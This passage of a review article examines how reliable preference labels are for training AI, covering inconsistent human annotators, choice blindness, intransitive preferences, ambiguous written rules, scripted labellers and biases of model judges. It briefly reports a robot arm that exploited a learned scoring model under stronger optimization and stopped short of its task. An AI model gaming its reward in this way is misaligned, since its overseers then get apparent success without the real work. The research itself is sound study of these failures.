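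The simplest alternative explanation is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, though they give no figures. They also point out that inconsistency depends on wording and content, so it can't all be random carelessness. This point is less persuasive for PRISM, where more than half of the 44 pairs concerned greetings, thanks or simple facts, on which a bored annotator would probably take the least care.

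Another objection is that existing statistical tools can handle the problem, for instance a Bradley-Terry model with a separate error rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available and that variation can carry information. An annotator who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. But a noise model treats a missing preference and one that depends on the wording as different amounts of the same error. The remedy for the first is to drop the label, and for the second it is to ask a better question.

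Some developers may think that RLHF already works well enough and that errors cancel out in large datasets. The researchers reply that errors don't cancel out if they lean in one direction, but their main evidence for such a lean is the 13-point gap, which is subject to the doubts above.

On cost, they estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They concede more to two other objections, accepting that human feedback may become less important as developers adopt other training signals, and that the effects may be too rare or small to matter. But they note that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on human judgments.

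### Scores and choices from the same people

Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses, so unstable ratings would matter less if the same people's choices were stable. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared the two formats using 720 prompts, each with two responses, from a dataset published by Anthropic. The 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate computer science course, each rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs, with the option of no preference.

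The researchers converted the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one, then checked how often each annotator's two answers matched. They matched 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. In 28% of cases, the annotator had a preference in one format but not the other, and in the remaining 12% the preference reversed.

Annotators agreed with themselves only a little more than they agreed with each other. When two annotators compared the same pair, they gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. They gave opposite preferences 19% of the time, while a single annotator reversed their own preference 12% of the time.

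A five-point scale is coarse, so an annotator could give two good responses a 4 and still prefer one of them. This explains some of the mismatches, but not the reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and choices may measure different things, much as prices and choices did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles. But their annotators never judged the same responses twice in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary changes of mind. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that much of this inconsistency could arise even when the format stays the same.

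### Defending a choice one did not make

We might expect annotators with firm preferences to notice when someone misreports their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method called choice blindness. In the original choice blindness experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly switched the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

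Wu asked 50 people recruited through Prolific to each choose the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, Wu showed the person one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. In one case, a participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to Venus as the morning star. When the page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

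Judging by their written reasons, participants often remembered more than they reported. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the reason matched the response the participant had originally chosen. Another 42 (21%) matched the swapped response, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have carried on because they assumed the website had made a mistake.

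The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. A person can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar texts and forget the details a moment later, especially when the page no longer shows both. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, which would have been a more direct test of stability. In ordinary annotation, the label records the annotator's original choice, without a swap.

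Wu's results cast doubt on whether written reasons are evidence of genuine preferences. In the 42 cases that matched the swapped response, participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The same doubt applies to the reasons annotators wrote for *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

### Stable but intransitive preferences

Even an annotator who gives the same answers every time may have no ordering to report. Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed an experiment to produce such cases using five gambles. Gamble A paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance of winning. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so gamble E paid $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, which made small differences hard to see.

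Suppose that from gamble A to gamble E, the prizes get smaller and the chances of winning get slightly better at each step. A person picks the larger prize when the chances look about the same, and the better chance when the difference is easy to see. That person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but picks E over A. These preferences form a cycle even though the person follows the same rule throughout. An annotator could do something similar by choosing the clearer response whenever two seem about equally accurate, and the more accurate one whenever the difference is obvious.

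Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in an earlier session and asked each to choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Several usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but usually chose E over A. Because Tversky had picked the students for this tendency, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, questioned whether even these students had intransitive preferences. Tversky had looked at which gamble in each pair a student chose most often. But if a person's ranking changes between occasions, those majority choices can form a cycle even when every ranking is transitive. For example, someone might rank three options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. They would then prefer A to B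 two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A.

If the person always has some ranking in mind, the three rates in such a cycle cannot add up to more than 200%, because any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. This allows rates of 65% each but rules out rates of 80% each. Regenwetter and colleagues applied limits of this kind to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment.

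A good fit does not prove that people's rankings vary. Someone with one fixed cycle who picks the wrong option 35% of the time would also produce rates of 65%. Asking each person to compare all three pairs in one sitting, and repeating this over several sittings, could help separate the two explanations. A person whose ranking changes only between sittings would give three answers that fit a single ranking each time, whereas a person with a fixed cycle would often give cyclic answers within a sitting.

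## What happens when expert rules do not settle every comparison?

A developer can ask an expert to write rules for what makes one output better than another, instead of relying on each annotator's own preferences. A person, a program or a language model then applies those rules to each pair. Written rules make labels easier to check, but they often leave a comparison undecided, or lead to different labels depending on who or what applies them.

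### How written rules produce labels

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training language models on written principles, is a well-known example. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how it produces labels. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a principle drawn at random from the list.

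Researchers who train simulated robots often generate preference labels with a short program called a scripted labeller. Each task has a reward function, a formula that gives points for things such as moving forward. The program totals the points in each of two clips of the robot's behavior and marks the clip with the higher total as preferred. Because every label comes from comparing two totals, the labels are complete and transitive. *RIME* (2024), a paper on training robots with unreliable labels, also describes scripted labellers that imitate human weaknesses. One reverses some labels at random, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip.

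An expert may also compare only some of the outcomes and leave an engineer to write the reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) developed a score for how well a reward function matches such an expert's preferences. They assume the preferences are transitive, but the expert doesn't have to compare every pair.

### Pairs that the rules do not cover

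Suppose an expert's rules establish only that A is better than B and that C is better than D. The rules leave four of the six pairs undecided, and six full rankings are consistent with them: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CDAB, CADB and CABD. Mathematicians call preferences like these a partial order, because they are transitive but do not compare every pair.

A developer who wants a label for every pair might record the four open pairs as ties. But a tie is a claim that two outputs are equally good, which the expert never made. The score proposed by Muslimani and colleagues shows the effect:

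score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they have opposite preferences. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the expert's labels. A reward function that ranks the outputs A, B, C, D agrees with both of the expert's preferences, so it gets the maximum score of 1. If the developer records the four pairs that the expert's rules leave open as ties, Y becomes 4 and the score falls to 2/√12, or 0.58, even though the reward function does not contradict the expert's rules.

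Deciding the four open pairs by coin flip is worse. Only six of the 16 possible outcomes match a full ranking. The other ten contain a cycle, so an expert with consistent views would usually appear to contradict herself.

The economist Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, argued that a rational person need not be able to compare every pair of options. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a doctor finds two medical answers equally good, correcting a small error in one should make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, perhaps because one is safer and the other more thorough, she may still be unable to choose after the correction. An annotation form can distinguish these cases by offering "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate answers.

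Aumann also showed that, under standard assumptions about choices between gambles, scores can reproduce all of a person's preferences even when those preferences leave some pairs unsettled. But a higher score then no longer implies a preference. A reward model trained on the example above might score A above C, and the expert's rules would neither support nor contradict that ranking.

Scripted labellers can have similar gaps, because the formula may leave out something important. In an example from *Preference Transformer* (2023), the scripted labeller preferred a clip in which a four-legged robot got closer to the goal in a maze, but a person preferred the other clip because the robot had flipped over in the first. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that the formula in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, rewards upright forward movement that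 human raters do not regard as walking.

### Ties between close scores

Problems also arise when rules treat small differences as ties. Suppose an expert scores answers A, B and C at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and scores within 0.5 of each other count as ties. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956) studied such preferences, including the earlier example of the coffee cups, in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. A semiorder is a set of preferences and ties that follows two rules:

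- If A beats B, B ties with C, and C beats D, then A beats D.
- If A beats B and B beats C, no other item ties with all three.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that any semiorder on a finite set can be described by scores and a fixed threshold. Developers can therefore check whether the ties in their labels could come from small differences on a single scale. The four open pairs in the earlier example fail this check if the developer records them as ties. A beats B, B ties with C, and C beats D, so A should beat D, but the developer has recorded that pair as a tie.

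Some scripted labellers deliberately use a threshold. For example, the Equal teacher described in *RIME* declares a tie when two clips' totals are close. Training then treats the tie as half a win for each clip, which pushes their scores together. With one label for each pair in the 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2 example, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores drop by about 0.76 from one clip to the next. The model would predict that A beats B 68% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. It would recover the right order but not reproduce the ties.

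Threshold ties can improve training. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training robots from preferences, found that on hard tasks, such as controlling a four-legged robot, the Equal teacher's labels were more useful than labels that always named the clip with the higher total. Skipping pairs in which both clips had low totals also helped.

### Criteria that conflict

An expert may have clear views on every criterion and still need a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to prefer whichever option wins on most criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from HELM, a project that tests language models on several criteria at once, to show how this can go wrong. The table ranks three models on formal logic questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

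| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time (seconds) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length (bytes) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A single expert who prefers whichever model wins on most criteria would therefore have cyclic preferences, just as a group of voters with different rankings can.

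Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They looked for any three of the 22 models that formed a cycle under any three of six metrics, which allows up to 30,800 combinations per subject. The finding therefore does not mean that cycles are typical.

A second analysis, of 83 groups of three to nine models, gives a better idea of the frequency. It used a slightly different set of six metrics, four for accuracy and two for efficiency. Across all the combinations, majority preferences were transitive in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But the four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so they nearly always agree and outvote a single efficiency metric. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, the figure fell to 80.84%. Transitivity also failed more often in larger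 groups of models. With three metrics, preferences were transitive in 98% of cases for three models and 80% for nine.

Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions that rule out cycles. Suppose the models can be placed along a line, for instance from small to large, so that scores on each criterion peak at one point and fall steadily on either side. If the number of criteria is odd, majority comparisons then always produce a ranking.

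An expert can avoid cycles by ranking the criteria in strict order of priority and looking at the second only when two options tie exactly on the first. With accuracy first, the ranking in the table is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. The drawback is that even a tiny gain in accuracy then outweighs any loss of speed.

Treating close scores as ties would soften this rule, but it can bring cycles back, as in Tversky's experiment with gambles.

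A weighted sum also prevents cycles, because it gives each option a single number. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) creates simulated users by scoring a robot's behavior on three features and giving each user different weights. The weights determine how much of one feature makes up for a lack of another, even in trade-offs that the expert never considered.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car earns 10 points for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so it ranks above a parked car. An expert who prefers the parked car would need to set the crash penalty above 90 points.

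Averaging each option's ranks also gives a ranking, but the order of two options can then depend on which others are compared. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank for accuracy, time and length, and then added another model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding it reversed the order of at least two of the original models.

### Ambiguity in the rules for language models

In Constitutional AI, the judge applies one randomly drawn principle at a time instead of combining them, so the same pair can get opposite labels on different draws if the principles conflict. He and colleagues point out that the principle of being as helpful as possible often conflicts with those about safety. If three equally likely principles ranked three responses the way the metrics in the table rank the models, the majority labels for the three pairs would form a cycle, as they can for a person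 whose ranking changes between occasions.

Judges can also read the same principle differently. An instruction to minimize harm might cover only physical harm or include harm to someone's feelings or reputation. To measure this ambiguity, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%.

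As with human annotators, disagreement looks more common in a panel of five than between two judges. If each model independently departed from a shared yes-or-no answer 13% of the time, the panel would fail to be unanimous in about half of the conversations. But for the panel to split in 85% of conversations, as it did on the two worst rules, each model would have to depart from the shared answer about a third of the time, so those rules are clearly hard to apply.

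Part of the problem may be that the rules are irrelevant to many of the conversations. For example, it's hard to say whether a recipe recognizes a right to equality. The original principles are for judging which of two responses is better in some respect, but He and colleagues rewrote them as requirements for a single response. Their figures therefore don't show how often judges would disagree about preference labels.

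The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the models how to interpret them, using 12 approaches based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest without this guidance. Guidance can make model judges more consistent, but the developer still has to decide which reading is right.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 prompts that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. Three models then judged whether the responses of five OpenAI models followed the rules.

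On 9.7% of the prompts where the five models' responses differed most, a majority of the judges found fault with all five responses or could not tell whether they complied. Where the responses were most similar, the figure was 0.7%. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that if several different responses all fail, the rules themselves are probably at fault. The prompts may also have been harder for the models. The result also depends heavily on the judges, and the 9.7% rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count against a response.

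The researchers' examples are more convincing. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. When a risky question might come from a legitimate researcher, a judge can fault a model whether it answers or refuses. In another example, a user asked how to build tools for self-defense. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges passed every response, so the responses would be tied if they were labeled only for compliance, even though some were more useful.

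The three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted a response that supplied one, because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that omitting well-established theories conflicted with the rules on factual accuracy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than mistakes. They chose difficult prompts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the judges would agree on ordinary conversations.

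### Scripted and human labels compared

Scripted labellers apply their formulas unambiguously, but people may not agree with the results. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared scripted labels with labels from a crowd of people on three simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control suite (standing, walking and running). The scripted labels were a good substitute for human ones in some circumstances. Robots trained on the two sets of labels could perform similarly even when the labels did not agree closely, though robots trained on human labels did better early in training.

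Agreement varies widely between tasks. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), human labels for a robot arm opening a drawer matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that were not ties. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a person and a scripted labeller each compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a drone learning to fly a loop. The person called 76 pairs ties, and the two agreed on 60.7% of the rest, a kappa of about 0.21.

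The drone researchers think the human labels and the formula disagree because the formula fails to capture what an observer values in the maneuver, not because the labelling was careless. A drone trained on the labels flew the loop in simulation and in reality, so the labels contained useful information. But with only one annotator, we can't tell how many of the disagreements were labelling mistakes.

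In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the formula on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a robot hand manipulating a pen, and on 55% in another. The researchers describe this as noise, but random guessing would contradict the formula on only about half of the pairs. Unless the 60% is a fluke of a small sample, the annotators were probably judging by something that the formula did not measure or scored in the opposite direction.

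Even labels with very high agreement can miss something that matters. In the drawer experiment, researchers trained a scoring model on 300 human labels and used it to choose the arm's movements. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the arm's planner favored high-scoring movements only slightly. When the planner searched harder for the highest score, the arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle and the drawer stayed shut every time.

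## What errors do model judges make?

Model judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that 19,500 model judgments cost less than $7, while the same number of human ones would cost about $82,000. But model judges have biases of their own, such as a preference for longer responses. They are also inconsistent, for instance changing their choice when the two responses swap places.

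### Position bias and indecision

A judge may favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, and separately Peiyi Wang and colleagues, drew attention to this in 2023. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge that picks whichever response comes first will choose a different response each time.

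A judge can also contradict itself when the order is swapped because it rates the two responses as equally good. If it picks at random each time, it will contradict itself on half of such pairs. The direction of the contradictions helps to show whether position plays a part. Random picks will favor the first position in about half of the contradictions. If the judge instead picks the response shown first 80% of the time, it will contradict itself on 68% of such pairs, and 94% of those contradictions will favor the first position.

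Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured position bias in six small model judges, which compared school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. When the order of the school texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-nano contradicted itself on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on 20%. But 61% of nano's contradictions favored the first position, compared with 97% of mini's. On the essays, 97% of mini's contradictions favored the second position. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

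Position bias and indecision often occur together. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on 34% of the pairs with the closest human ratings but only 4% of those with ratings furthest apart. It seems to have relied on position mostly when it could hardly distinguish the texts.

The order of the two responses affects some judges more than others. Feng and colleagues tested three models on 1,120 pairs and allowed ties. When the order was swapped, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave conflicting answers on 25% of the pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76%. A judge that chose at random among the three possible answers would conflict on 67%, which is the highest rate expected of any judge unaffected by order.

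Some researchers instead look at whether swapping the answers changes the judge's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the answer that people preferred. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did this in *LFQA-HP-1M*, using a sample of their 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. The swap raised GPT-4o's accuracy by half a point and lowered that of Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout by about two points. However, a judge with strong position bias can also show little change in accuracy. If people prefer the first answer in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer is 50% accurate in both orders.

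The usual remedy is to ask for a judgment in both orders, then average the two or record a tie when they conflict.

### Length and style

One way to check for length bias is to count how often the judge chose the longer answer when it disagreed with people. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did so in 248 of 419 disagreements (59%) and Gemini-2.5-flash in 248 of 432 (57%). Llama-4-Scout did so in 232 of 431 (54%), which could be chance.

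These counts suggest a bias toward length, but they also depend on how often people preferred the shorter answer. If people preferred it in most pairs, even a judge that made errors at random would mostly err toward the longer one. It would be better to compare error rates, dividing the number of errors toward the longer answer by the number of pairs in which people preferred the shorter one, and the number of errors toward the shorter answer by the number of pairs in which people preferred the longer one.

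Researchers can also correct for answer length. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) does this for AlpacaEval, which ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The correction uses a statistical model of how length affects the judge's choices to estimate what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long. For 20 models, it raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's ranking from human votes from 0.81 to 0.95, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

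Length may have distorted the original ranking less than the increase suggests, because Xu and colleagues used a version of Arena's ranking that had already been adjusted for the influence of style, including length, on human votes. Removing the effect of length from the judge's choices would bring the two rankings closer together even if human voters liked long answers as much as the judge did.

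Style is harder to isolate because most changes in style also affect how good a response is. Jahan and colleagues altered answers and compared GPT-4o's choices with the original human labels. Replacing words with synonyms reduced its accuracy by about 3%, while small spelling changes reduced it by about 11%. Synonyms should rarely change which answer is better, so the 3% drop suggests that GPT-4o is slightly sensitive to wording. The 11% drop is harder to interpret because people might also have chosen differently if they had seen the misspelled answers. A more direct test would be to give a judge two versions of one response that differ only in formatting.

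### Preference for its own outputs and for related models

A judge has a self-preference bias if it rates its own outputs more highly than their quality justifies. Measuring this requires independent evidence of quality, because a strong model's outputs may deserve high ratings. *SAGE* (2025) describes a judge that can search for evidence before it marks an answer. Without search, GPT-3.5 marked 81% of its own answers to a set of ambiguous questions as correct. With search, the figure fell to 64%, close to the answers' score of 0.63 for word overlap with reference answers.

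Favoritism may not explain the whole 17-point gap. A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one will probably also miss the mistake when it grades that answer. It might be equally lenient toward the same mistake in another model's answer. Researchers can separate favoritism from ignorance by checking whether a judge overrates its own answers more than it overrates other models' answers of the same quality. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of its gap is weak evidence about current judges.

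A related bias can arise when developers train one model on the outputs of another. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines judges related to the model that generated the training data, meaning that the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favored student models trained on data from a related model. The paper concludes that this bias is common and harder to detect than previously identified biases. One likely reason is that the student has a different name and developer from the judge, so people don't think to exclude the judge.

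Suppose two developers start from the same model, and one trains it on outputs from model X while the other uses outputs from model Y. X and Y then judge the two students' answers to the same questions. If X prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time, and Y prefers those same answers only 45% of the time, the 15-point difference can't come from the quality of the answers, because both judges saw the same ones. The difference alone doesn't show whether X, Y or both are biased. A judge unrelated to either model, or a group of people, could help settle that.

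### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge that considers both quality and length can be consistent but wrong, like one that always picks the longer response. Suppose it scores each response by taking its quality and adding one point for every 100 words. Responses A, B and C have a quality of 3, 2 and 1, and they are 100, 300 and 500 words long. Their scores are 4, 5 and 6, so the judge ranks them C, B, A, the reverse of their quality. It would give the same ranking if the responses were shown in a different order.

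Tests of consistency can detect position bias because a response's position can change between comparisons. They can't detect a judge's preference for a certain style or for its own outputs, because a response's style and authorship stay the same in every comparison.

Feng and colleagues argue that consistency can still indicate accuracy. If at least four of a judge's verdicts must change before they fit any ranking, at least four are wrong. But this is only a minimum number of errors, and it is zero for the length-biased judge above. Feng and colleagues also found that, across 13 models, the less consistent judges made more errors against two sets of reference labels, with Spearman correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. One set came from a test in which the worse response is designed to be appealing. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but weak models tend to be both inconsistent and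 inaccurate, so the correlation doesn't show that the most consistent of several strong judges is the most accurate.

Combining judges does not remove a bias that they share. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges' choices and gives more weight to judges whose choices follow a common ranking more consistently. On a set of news summaries, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.505, from 0.494 with equal weights. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges are consistent and prefer longer responses, the combined ranking may keep that preference. Human reference labels can have the same bias, and then comparing the judges with them won't reveal it.

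### Scores that contradict comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its direct comparisons. It counts a pair as inconsistent if the higher-scoring response loses or ties in the direct comparison, or if the scores are equal but the judge prefers one response.

The second condition makes the measure strict, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record slight preferences, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of human annotators.

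The researchers tested judges on questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, two sets of prompts for comparing chatbots. They also developed a remedy, called TrustJudge.

| Judge | Score conflicts, standard method | Score conflicts, TrustJudge | Non-transitive sets of five, standard method | Non-transitive sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
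| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

To score a response, TrustJudge asks the judge for a number on a 100-point scale and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. On a simpler five-point scale, a judge might give one response a 62% probability of a 3 and 38% of a 4, which averages 3.38. Another response might get 95% for a 3 and 5% for a 2, which averages 2.95. The standard method would give both responses a 3 and hide the difference.

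Wang, Song and colleagues also used the finer scores to choose preference pairs for training language models, then tested the models on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. A Llama model trained this way had a win rate of 24.2%, compared with 20.9% when trained using five-point scores. After a correction for length, the rates were 20.5% and 19.1%. The same correction cut the gain for a Qwen model by about half, so part of the improvement may have come from longer answers.

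### Non-transitive sets

The last two columns of the table show how often a set of five responses contains at least one violation of transitivity. Wang, Song and colleagues count a violation if A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. They also count it if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie.

A set of five contains ten triads (groups of three), and one non-transitive triad makes the whole set non-transitive. If violations occurred independently, a rate of 1.6% per triad would produce the 15.2% in the table for Llama-3.1-70B. The same judge had a lower rate for sets of four, 7.2%, because each contains only four triads. Rates for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

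The standard method in this experiment also creates many ties. The model judges each pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting judgments count as a tie. Position bias and indecision therefore produce ties, which then break transitivity.

TrustJudge reduces ties by adding the judge's probabilities from both orders of the two answers. Suppose that in one order the judge gives A a 60% chance of being better, B 30% and a tie 10%, and in the other order the figures are 45%, 50% and 5%. The standard method records a tie because each answer wins once. TrustJudge chooses A because its total is 105, compared with 80 for B and 15 for a tie.

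TrustJudge produces fewer ties, so there are fewer violations that involve ties, but this explains only part of the fall in violations. Breaking the ties at random would have created new cycles. The large fall therefore suggests that the judge's probabilities contain a consistent preference even when its verdicts conflict. That preference could still be a bias, for example toward longer responses.

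Agreement with human-checked labels also rose, by 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B. But this measure counts a judge's tie as wrong whenever the reference label isn't a tie. A judge that guessed a winner in those cases would be right about half the time, so the increase doesn't prove that the judges became much better at telling good responses from bad ones.

### Cycles and broken ties

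A cycle is stronger evidence against a single ordering than a triad that fails only because of ties. Ties may come from differences too small to notice, as with the coffee cups.

Brocai and Becker counted cycles separately from transitivity violations that involve ties. None of the six judges produced a cycle on either set of texts. Triads with two ties and one preference made up 4% to 29% of all triads, depending on the judge. In at most 5% of triads, A beat B and B beat C, but A and C tied. Brocai and Becker say ties also account for 85% to 90% of the violations that Wang, Song and colleagues found.

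The absence of cycles depends partly on the method. Brocai and Becker count a pair as a tie if the judge changes its choice when the pair's order is swapped, which removes the pairs most likely to be part of a cycle. The number of triads also seems to have been small. The lowest rate above zero is 0.4%, or about one triad in 250, so cycles that occur in fewer than 1% of triads could easily have been missed.

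Jahan and colleagues found cycles in model judges' choices in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They asked each judge to pick the better of two answers, without ties, and took the majority choice from three attempts. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

Some triads are treated as untestable because two comparisons already rule out a cycle. If B beats both A and C, for instance, the third comparison can't create one. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of all triads, or in 50% of those that could still form a cycle after two comparisons. All three judges' cycle rates were well below both figures.

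Position bias could explain some of these cycles. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with pairs in the order A and B, B and C, C and A. A judge that always picked the first answer would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Repeating the same question three times would not fix this. The three judges differed widely in consistency, with GPT-4o producing the fewest cycles, but they agreed with people at almost the same rate, between 68% and 69%.

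Some cycles remain even when position has no effect on the judge's choices. Xu and colleagues found a few among the instructions where GPT-4-Turbo kept its preference in all three pairs of answers after their order was swapped. The judge may have used different criteria for different pairs. Across all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% in every comparison, not far below the 25% expected from random choices.

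### Rankings that depend on the baseline

AlpacaEval compares every model with one baseline model instead of with all the others. To test whether the choice of baseline matters, Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of the positions.

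Yet when the researchers averaged the judge's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the models, though the preferences still didn't quite fit a Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small deviations like this can change the order of two similar models. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions.

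A ranking can also change with the baseline when the judge makes no mistakes, so such a change doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent. Suppose that model A's answers always have a quality of 5, while half of model B's have a quality of 9 and the other half a quality of 1. Against a baseline that always scores 3, A wins every time and B wins half the time. Against a baseline that always scores 7, A never wins and B still wins half the time. The ranking reverses even though the judge's preferences on each question are transitive, because a win rate against a single baseline doesn't capture how much the quality of a model's answers varies.

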